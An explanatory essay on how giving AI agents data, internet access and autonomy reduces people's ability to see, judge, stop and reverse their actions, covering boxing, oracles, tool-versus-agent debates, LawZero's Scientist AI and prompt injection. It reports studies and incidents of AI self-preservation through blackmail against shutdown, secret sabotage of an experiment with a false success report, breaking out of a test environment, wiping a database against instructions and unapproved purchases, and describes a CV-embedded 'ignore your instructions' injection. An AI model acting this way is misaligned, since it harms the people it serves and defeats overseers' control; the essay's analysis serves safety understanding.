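# The trade-off between AI capability and control: how data, internet access and autonomy reduce oversight

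## What is given to an AI system, and what overseeing it means

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Agents become more useful when people give them broad data, internet access and freedom to act without approval. Many writers on AI safety and governance hold that each of these also makes it harder for people to see, check, stop or undo what an agent does, so making an agent more capable reduces control over it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "capability" and "control" mean. Both words have several meanings, which an everyday case helps to distinguish.

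### One assistant at four settings

Take an AI assistant in the purchasing office of a small manufacturer, and the manager who uses it.

At the first setting, the assistant only drafts text. The manager pastes in a supplier's letter and gets back a draft reply. She sees everything the assistant had to work with, because she supplied it, and everything it produced. If the draft is bad, she deletes it, and nobody outside the office sees it.

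At the second setting, the assistant reads all eleven years of her mailbox. It can now find a thread she had forgotten and tell her whether the company has agreed to these payment terms before. She can open the messages it cites, but to see what it left out she would have to do the search herself. There is little to undo, since the mailbox is unchanged, but a detail from a colleague's salary dispute could now appear in a draft to a supplier, and she can delete it only if she notices it.

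In the third setting, the assistant can send mail and browse the web. It can ask six suppliers for quotes, read their price lists and fill in an order form. Before each message or order goes out, she sees an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action. She sees the message but seldom the web pages that influenced it. Once she approves the message, it goes to another company's server and she cannot recall it. She can send a correction, and may be able to cancel an order if the supplier agrees.

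At the fourth setting the assistant has the same tools and works overnight without prompts. By morning it has compared forty suppliers, negotiated with nine and accepted an offer. She sees a summary and, if she asks for it, a log of several hundred steps. She could have stopped the work at any time, but she was asleep. She now depends on other people to undo what it did, and the supplier whose offer it accepted at two in the morning may already have bought the steel.

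### Capability, access and autonomy

The same underlying model can be used in all four settings, with the same capability, meaning what it can do under ideal conditions, regardless of what its owners allow in practice. The drafting assistant could already write a letter accepting an offer, but it had no way to send one. What changes is the model's surroundings, which the *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes using three terms. An affordance is a resource or opportunity a system has for affecting the world, such as the mailbox or the web connection. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a given way, such as reading mail but not sending it. The deployment context is what a system is used for and the environment it runs in. An army might use one system to transliterate archive documents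 and another, in the same environment, to help with targeting, but only the targeting system would be in what the Playbook classes as a high-stakes context.

An AI system needs both an affordance and the matching permission to take an action. In the Playbook's example, a system with access to a social media site but no permission to publish there can only read posts. A system with permission to publish but no access to the site cannot publish either.

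This holds only where something enforces the permission. Stix and colleagues also describe two incidents in which nothing did. A coding system wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to make no changes. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible steps. Neither user had permitted the action, but both systems could still take it because no technical barrier stopped them.

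Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 public incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's approved scope, and in 13 the agent carried on rather than stopping. The figure of 20 is probably inflated, because attempts stopped by a technical block are less likely to be reported. Even so, the audit is a reason to consider what an agent tries to do separately from what its environment allows.

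Between the third setting and the fourth, the manager removes the approval prompts but adds no affordance. This raises the assistant's operational autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Raising autonomy is in a sense widening a permission, but autonomy needs its own name because designers can vary it while the tools stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability and from the environment, and grades it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the first setting the manager is an operator, giving commands for specific pieces of work. At the fourth she is closest to an observer, although she only observes the next morning.

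An AI agent can have more tools than another and still have less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts an agent with few tools and no supervision with one that has broad tool access and keeps asking its user for feedback. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs but not how much it involves its user.

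### Oversight, control and the four abilities

The manager's losses are also of two kinds, loss of oversight and loss of control. Oversight is people's ability to observe what a system does, judge it and learn of problems. Control is their ability to direct, constrain, stop or reverse what it does. A manager who reads the log at breakfast has oversight of the night's work but no control over most of it. Someone who can switch the system off but doesn't know what it is doing has control without oversight, and so has no good way to decide when to switch it off.

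Laws and standards often treat control and oversight as the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them mainly by timing and purpose. It defines control as acting before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight as detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives against future ones. Under this scheme, a bank that discovers and reverses a fraudulent transfer is exercising oversight, whereas a definition based on what people are able to do would count the reversal as control. The label matters little. The paper's more useful point, that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control to act through, holds under either definition. For example, if testers attack a system before its release and find a fault, they prevent no harm until someone fixes the fault or restricts the system.

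The two definitions break down into four abilities. Oversight consists of seeing, which means having a view or a record of what the system did, and judging, which means being able to tell whether the system acted correctly. Control consists of stopping and reversing. Stopping means refusing an action beforehand, or pausing, redirecting or shutting down a system already at work. Reversing means undoing the effects of an action.

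Others divide oversight in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that separates auditability (whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions) from legibility (whether they can understand them). Its principle of interruptibility requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The EU's AI Act sets similar legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interpret an output, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button.

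Any of the four can fail while the others still work. A programmer may see every line of code that a language model changes in a large system and still be unable to judge the change as it happens, because, as Manheim and Homewood observe, even the people developing such systems often do not understand what a change will affect. Speed can make it impossible to stop a system. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any human to step in. Manheim and Homewood regard detecting failures as the one ability that every form of oversight needs. Repair also depends on it, because people will not undo an error they have not noticed, however good the undo function is.

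### Losing control, by route and by degree

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, distinguishes a passive and an active form. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions are so opaque, complex or fast that people cannot oversee them meaningfully or have no reason to try. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. If the manager finds the log in order for six months and then stops opening it, she has taken a step towards the passive form, even though the assistant has not resisted her and all her controls still work. If the assistant set up a mail filter to hide suppliers' complaints from her, that would be an active case.

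Researchers disagree about which form deserves more attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive form to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions, but covers only active cases in which a system seeks power, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on what humans can no longer do rather than on what the AI can do. By that measure, the unread log matters even if the assistant never hides anything.

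Neither form implies a particular amount of damage. To describe the damage, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, which they place along the axes of severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | The wiped database; Operator's purchase |
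| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, which people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people take the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction |

The degrees come from a literature review by Stix and colleagues, who found 40 scenarios of loss of control in 130 works. Only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of economic cost. They scored each of these as 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a cost of $550 trillion scores 100 and every tenfold increase adds almost seven points. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.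 Eight scenarios fell in the bounded range and four, all extinctions, in the strict one. None fell below the border, so they infer that a deviation is not loss of control, though some deviations may be early warnings of it.

That inference is weaker than the graph makes it look. Both axes use the same cost estimate, so the plot cannot separate how severe a disaster is from how long it lasts. People who write scenarios about advanced AI also have little reason to describe small mishaps, so the absence of such mishaps from the literature is weak evidence for excluding them from the term. Official definitions differ on where to draw this line. As Stix and colleagues point out, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, covers the wiped database. The definition in the *International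 AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the database case falls far short of that. The distinction is still useful because it keeps a mistaken purchase from being counted as a catastrophe. Nearly anything the purchasing assistant could get wrong in one night would be a deviation.

### The thesis, strong and weak

More precisely, the trade-off is that the additions that make an AI system most useful tend to weaken one or more of the four abilities. Once the system had access to the mailbox, the manager found it harder to judge its answers, since she could no longer check one fully without repeating the search. Letting it send mail made its actions harder to reverse. When it ran unattended overnight, she saw what it had done hours late, and nobody was awake to stop it.

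Stix and colleagues write that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its user's knowledge, and that limiting a system's affordances and permissions makes it less useful. They advise granting only what a task needs, but expect economic and strategic pressure to grant more.

High capability alone does not make an AI system hard to control. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* classes AlphaFold, an AI system for protein folding, as highly intelligent within its domain and easy to control, because it lacks autonomy and generality. Oversight can also decrease without any misbehavior by the system. Even if the assistant made no mistakes all year, the manager would see less of its work, and see it later, than when it only wrote drafts.

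The thesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that any agent with enough access to be really useful, whatever its design, leaves people less able to see, judge, stop or reverse what it does. The weak version is that the trade-off holds for present designs and incentives, but better engineering or rules could shrink or even remove it. Evidence from today's agents can support the weak version, but it cannot establish the strong one, which needs an argument about every possible design and which a single working counterexample would refute.

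Published positions fall between the two. Manheim and Homewood cite Brcic and Yampolskiy for the view that robust control of the most advanced AI is fundamentally impossible, and many other experts for the milder view that it may require fundamental advances or changes in how developers build these systems. The *Singapore Consensus*, in a passage on setting the bounds of acceptable behaviour, states that safe design will always sacrifice some useful capability, but that a better understanding of which capabilities do harm can minimise the loss. This is a strong claim that a trade-off exists, but it says only a modest amount about the size of the trade-off, which is mostly what a manager would need to know when deciding whether to leave the assistant running overnight.

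## The argument that a confined AI is safe but useless

The oldest argument for the strong version starts from an AI system with no access to anything. Writers on AI risk used it long before anyone could buy an agent, in reply to people who proposed boxing. Boxing means keeping a very capable AI system on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only with a few trained gatekeepers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

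1. An AI system with no effect on the world is safe, and it is useless.
2. Any channel that lets the system have useful effects can also carry effects that people do not want.
3. So people begin to lose safety as soon as they begin to use the system.

### The channel called Alice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make nearly this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, they predict human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at mental work, with anything like present methods. They recall that they used to tell proponents of boxing that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and keeping everyone away. But a buried AI cannot cure cancer, they said, and people want superintelligent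 AI because they want effects on that scale.

The natural reply is to let the AI communicate through one narrow channel, such as conversation with a single person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to order parts, run processes and assemble devices without fully understanding what they are for. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act in the physical world, using Alice as its arms and legs.

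The Alice argument does not require the AI to persuade its gatekeeper, although many readers take it as a claim that a clever AI could. Yudkowsky did once win a bet that he could persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out while he played the AI in a private chat. But the argument holds even if Alice is incorruptible and follows her procedures to the letter. Every instruction passes through her, so she can see it and refuse it, but she cannot judge it and so has no good grounds for refusing one instruction rather than another. Once the device is running, she may also be unable to reverse what it does. The purchasing manager is in the same position whenever she approves a contract she cannot assess, even though nothing goes out without her signature.

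Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate quaint, because developers, partly for fear of less cautious rivals, connect their systems to the internet and to users' mail, photos and calendars. They also limit the argument to AI that does not want good outcomes. They think it hopeless to confine such an AI and somehow get good results from it anyway, but they allow that people might one day build a smarter-than-human AI that does want good outcomes. The danger of an open channel therefore depends on whether the AI has purposes of its own. An AI that picks its answers to serve such a purpose will use the channel for it. An AI without such purposes can still make mistakes, and its operators can still misuse it, but it will not look for the answer that most benefits itself.

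### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the main early study, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation, precautions against it manipulating its questioners, and restrictions on what people may ask it. They also considered utility indifference, which means designing the system's goals so that it gains nothing from a particular event, such as being switched off. They found weaknesses in all of these methods. An oracle might bribe or blackmail its questioners, or give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release.

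"Thinking Inside the Box" concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. This conclusion is milder than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, because it allows that confinement could provide some safety while the system is in use.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates methods that limit what an AI system can do from methods that shape its goals. Boxing is a limiting method, and so is what Bostrom calls stunting, which restricts a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. With too little stunting, the system may find a way to make itself more intelligent, but with too much it is just another piece of dumb software. Withholding information is also hard, because a sufficiently capable system could learn a good deal about its makers and surroundings from its own source code and circuitry.

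Bostrom then compared four types of system, which the purchasing office can illustrate.

| Type | What it does | In the purchasing office |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Tells the manager which supplier is likely to deliver on time |
| Genie | Carries out one command, then waits for the next | Orders forty tonnes of steel and stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, open-ended aims without waiting for commands | Runs the company's purchasing for years |
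| Tool | Computes a result, with no design for pursuing goals | Sorts quotes by price |

Confinement suits an oracle best, since an oracle only answers questions and needs just one narrow channel. A genie has to act in the world to carry out commands, so most of the confinement has to be removed. Bostrom suggested giving a genie a preview function, which would predict the main results of a command and ask for confirmation before acting. This resembles today's approval prompts, and it helps only as far as the user can judge the prediction. He also noted that an oracle would give enormous power to whoever was allowed to question it. Confinement doesn't protect against misuse of that power, because the people misusing it would be outside the box.

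Bostrom doubted that the tool was harmless, although it looks safer than the others in the group, because a powerful search can find solutions that its users never imagined. His example was an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. They left out the capacitor, a part that such a circuit normally needs. The program found a design that worked anyway, by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Nobody would say the program wanted to reach the outside world, but it still found a channel that the researchers did not know they had given it. This is good evidence that people cannot always list a system's channels in advance.

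### The dispute over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a long 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it then displays the route and he does the driving.

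*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of tools and agents. Both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A in a form that people can follow, together with its likely consequences and the alternatives that would also score well. If a system were asked to prevent human suffering, it might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all disease. An agent might carry out the killing, but a tool would show both plans to a person, who would choose the cure.

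Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from boxing. A box restrains a system that has its own aims, and he thought a tool had none. He expected general AI to be a tool by default. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would be far from trivial to build, and that it was not obvious developers would or should build one.

The report is the weak point in the proposal. A plan to cure all disease has millions of consequences, and whatever writes the report must pick out the few that the reader would care about. If it leaves out an important one, the reader approves the plan without knowing about it, much as Alice does. This problem doesn't arise with Google Maps because its users already know what matters about a route and will soon notice if the route is wrong.

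*Tools want to become agents* adds that even an honest report from a tool AI could lead its owner to make it an agent. A tool asked for the best plan within its owner's means will look for the most effective use of the owner's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out itself. The owner can refuse, but only by turning down the best available plan.

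The most influential reply to Karnofsky's side was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that an AI that waits for a person to approve each action is slower and less economically valuable than one that acts on its own. The essay also argues that a system that can choose its own actions will become more intelligent, because it can pick the examples it learns from, run an experiment to settle a doubt, and decide how long to think about a hard case. A passive system takes whatever data its makers supply.

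The purchasing assistant was equally capable at all four settings, but Gwern argues that autonomy affects capability over a longer period, because acting is part of how a system becomes capable. If so, developers who withheld autonomy during training would end up with a system that both does less and understands less.

Language models have since acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world, which Gwern's argument gives little reason to expect. Contrary to what Karnofsky expected, developers then turned those models into agents by adding tools and using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that this was more than a commercial choice, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They cite an OpenAI model, o1, that broke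 out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. The incident shows that training for results can produce initiative that nobody asked for, though a few such cases cannot establish that it always will.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered an alternative to both in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. One service might propose designs, another test them and another look for flaws in the tests. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any single system having long-term goals in the world. In the office, one program would read price lists, another would draft orders and a third would check the drafts against company policy, but none of them would be in charge of purchasing.

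Drexler's account makes it plausible that much useful work can be done without a broad agent. People could still combine the services into such an agent, and Drexler did not think otherwise. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which he treats the importance of worries about agents as "assumed, not debated".

### Scientist AI, and what became of it

The most developed recent proposal for a capable AI that is not an agent is Scientist AI, which deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They foresee it helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and assisting research on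 building smarter AI safely.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, says that agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. It plans to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. A box limits only affordances, while Scientist AI is also meant to limit the aims that would make an open channel dangerous.

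LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* sets out a design built around a Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, the developers label measurements, proven mathematics and the results of running code as facts. They label all other text as a record of what someone said, noting who said it, where and when. The Predictor then has to explain why people write threats, flattery and lies, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue such texts with more of the same.

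LawZero's other safeguard, consequence invariance, requires that the training signal depend only on how well the Predictor's probabilities fit a fixed set of data, not on what happens after someone reads them. Training therefore never rewards the Predictor for making its own predictions come true, as a footballer could by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly.

A person may still do harm with an accurate answer, so the design includes a guardrail. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If that estimate is 30%, far above any sensible threshold for a poison, the user receives only a symbol that means "no prediction".

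In July 2026 Bengio's team published a formal safety case, which LawZero summarises in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The safety case contains a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The Predictor could do serious harm only by giving coordinated false answers to many questions, and training penalises such errors and never encourages them. LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

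If the assumptions hold, this answers the fear of a scheming oracle. But an accurate system isn't always useful. In the toxin example, the Predictor had an accurate answer and the system withheld it, though a chemist working on an antidote might have had good reason to ask. Lowering the threshold stops more poisoners but also blocks more honest chemists. Better predictions can reduce both kinds of error but don't remove the trade-off.

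The proof also does not cover agentic uses, which account for much of the demand. For the Predictor to do a night's purchasing, someone would have to add scaffolding, which is ordinary code that puts questions to it and acts on the answers. LawZero acknowledges that its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises the programme, arguing that nothing in the system itself keeps the Predictor free of scaffolding, only a decision by the people in charge. This matters more because LawZero describes agentic extensions as the current direction of its research.

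LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the programme. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the plans include a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. According to an admiring article from November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will initially watch other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. Until those products exist, nobody can measure how often the guardrail would withhold something useful. By starting with a guardrail for agents, LawZero also concedes something to Gwern, since such a guardrail is needed only if people keep using agents.

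### Outputs that people can check

The argument is convincing about two extremes, an AI sealed in a concrete bunker and a superintelligence with unrestricted internet access, but it is much less informative about the settings in between. Let *u* be the usefulness of a particular way of using an AI system, and *r* the risk it brings. In the bunker, both are zero. According to the premise about channels, *r* is above zero whenever *u* is. These premises don't determine the ratio of *r* to *u*, which could be tiny for one use and enormous for another. For example, a pocket calculator also satisfies the premises, because someone could use it to design a bomb, but nobody considers it as dangerous as a sovereign.

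Bengio and colleagues list several intermediate settings for agents, which limit the system's knowledge to one field, the range of its actions, or how far ahead it can plan. The amount of information a system can send can also vary. An answer of *k* bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, so a yes or no lets a system choose between two messages and twenty bits between about a million, while the blueprint of a machine may run to many millions of bits. A single bit can still be disastrous if the question is whether to launch a missile, and a series of short answers can convey much more than one. Even so, a yes or no leaves very little room to hide a plan.

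Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the outputs worth having from a superintelligence are rich ones that nobody could verify. They compare verifying them to understanding a machine from an advanced alien civilisation with strong reasons to deceive us. The argument depends heavily on such outputs being unverifiable, because if people can confirm that a rich output is good without trusting whatever produced it, they can open a wide channel with little added risk.

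Mathematical proofs are one important class of outputs that even an untrustworthy oracle could safely supply, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*. Finding a proof may take insight beyond any human's, but checking it is a mechanical procedure. If a confined AI system proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for decades, the proof could be checked mechanically even if it ran to thousands of lines that no expert had yet followed.

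The system's operators could check the proof with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. If Lean accepted it, they would know the proof was correct even if nobody understood it yet. Lean applies the same rules whether the author is a mathematician, an honest AI or a scheming one. People would still have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it says what they meant, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

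Lean would check only the proof, not what else the system did while producing it. A prover with an internet connection could write a flawless proof and also break into somebody's server. Boxing therefore still makes sense. If the prover is isolated and only what Lean accepts is released, very little gets out that people cannot judge. Lean also does not test whether a result is harmless. A fast method for factoring large numbers, with a correct proof that it works, would pass the check and undermine much of the encryption now in use. Still, a confined prover is useful, and people give up almost none of their ability to see, judge or stop what it does. It is a counterexample to the strong version of the trade-off, but only for work that can be checked this well.

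People can check some of a confined AI's work without having to trust the AI. Anyone can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, and a short program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes. If engineers have written an exact specification for a program, they can demand a proof that the code meets it. But most software has only tests, which cover the cases that somebody thought of, and a system with permission to edit the tests can pass by changing them.

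Open-ended research is harder to check. MINT Research's newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the original papers then scored the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The check worked, but it relied on people who had already answered the questions, and a company that wants an AI to do new research will not have such people.

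A drug programme can be partly checked. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds to its target without trusting the AI that proposed it. Finding out whether the molecule is safe and effective in patients takes years of trials, and no measurement can establish whether the programme should have chosen a different disease or whether its managers were right to abandon another molecule. Business decisions are even harder to check, because profits arrive late, depend partly on luck, and can't be compared with what another decision would have earned. A purchasing manager can confirm in minutes that her AI assistant added up forty quotes correctly. If it recommends a three-year contract with one supplier, she will need most of that time to learn how the supplier performs, and she will never learn how the other thirty-nine would have done.

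## Access to data

An assistant that recommends a three-year contract with one supplier is mostly guessing unless it can see how that supplier has behaved before. A manager's mailbox might show three late deliveries and an apology, and her calendar might show that the factory closes for maintenance in the week the contract starts. An assistant that can read both also has to ask her fewer questions. Without them it would have to ask about payment terms, delivery dates and who signs, and answering enough of these questions could take her as much effort as doing the work herself.

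Many of the tasks that companies advertise need data from several places. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted that Microsoft's assistant Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what, according to The Next Web article *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Such an assistant would need the chats, a browser, a credit card and a home address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security guide for developers, also lists private data among the things agents need, because it helps them plan their work and tailor it to the user.

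### Knowledge the overseer lacks

To judge a proposal, the manager has to know roughly what information it is based on. Suppose the assistant leaves a supplier off a shortlist because of a dispute nine years ago that the manager has forgotten. She sees a sensible shortlist and has no reason to ask about the missing supplier.

Broad access also lets a system connect facts that are harmless separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what agents would do with such a connection in its experiment *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). In the main scenario, described in Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. One email revealed that an executive planned to shut the system down that afternoon, and others revealed that the same executive was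 having an affair. Claude had not been told to do harm, but in 96 of 100 runs it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate for Meta's Llama 4 was 12%, according to Live Science. In another scenario, Claude leaked sensitive information to a rival company whose aims were closer to Claude's. In a third, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room. Written instructions not to endanger people reduced the blackmail and espionage but did not eliminate them.

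Access to the mailbox gave each model the opportunity to make threats, but whether it did so depended heavily on the model, as the gap between 96% and 12% shows. Nolan reports that the threats grew more sophisticated when the models had company tools and data.

The researchers had deliberately removed nearly every alternative, so that each model had to choose between failure and harm. They also noted that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged the models to use both. In a real mailbox, the two emails would be among thousands, and a real agent could object to the shutdown instead. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a workplace assistant would blackmail anyone, but they do show that models could pick compromising facts out of company mail and work out how to use them.

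Anthropic has since changed its training. The company's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the examples to include the model's ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the evaluation without resorting to blackmail.

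That score is weaker evidence than it sounds. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card, or safety report, for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for an expanded set of these scenarios. The model had often remarked that they were tests, and the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real case. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several vendors. The models refused to do the harm, but the paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

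*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. It read in old messages that the project lead had overruled its objections to an experiment and restricted its right to post. It also found in the code that the experiment would load a substitute file without checking it. It planted a file that made the experiment do nothing, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions. The lead had written some of the old messages, but she did not know what the agent had concluded from them.

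Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and the ten other models did so in none of their 200 combined runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues also cite one real incident, in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

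### Documents that carry instructions

Anyone who knows the manager's email address can send her text, some of which may be meant for her AI assistant. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him. The model should treat the line as part of the CV it is scoring, but it may obey it instead. The candidate needed no access to the recruiter's system except the ability to submit a document.

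Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the surname so that the database never runs the surname as a command. David C argues that a language model doesn't allow this separation. It receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritise the manager's request. Both make an attack harder, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two kinds of text. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers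 can stop SQL injection.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a formal version of this argument. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, converts instructions and data into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. The theorem shows that such a network cannot perfectly prevent attacks if nothing enforces a separation between the text that controls it and the text it merely processes. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one memory but use outside mechanisms to enforce the difference, so a new architecture might do the same for language models. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed. It supports the weak version of the trade-off, which concerns present designs, and leaves the strong version open.

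Separating instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect an agent even if it follows no outside instructions. For example, an assistant following only its manager's instructions could pay a fraudster if the invoice listed the fraudster's account number.

Attackers already use prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, reports that a recent attack on the AI coding assistant Cline began with a prompt injection and installed a rogue copy of the agent OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Each copy had full access to the system it ran on.

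### More text than anyone can review

The manager could read everything before the assistant does to catch planted instructions, but this would take longer than doing the assistant's work by hand. If she has received forty messages a day for eleven years, at 250 working days a year, her mailbox holds 110,000 messages. Reading them at thirty seconds each would take her about 917 hours, or 23 working weeks. Reading only a sample would do little to catch rare problems. If a single message contains a planted instruction, a random sample of 100 has less than one chance in a thousand of including it.

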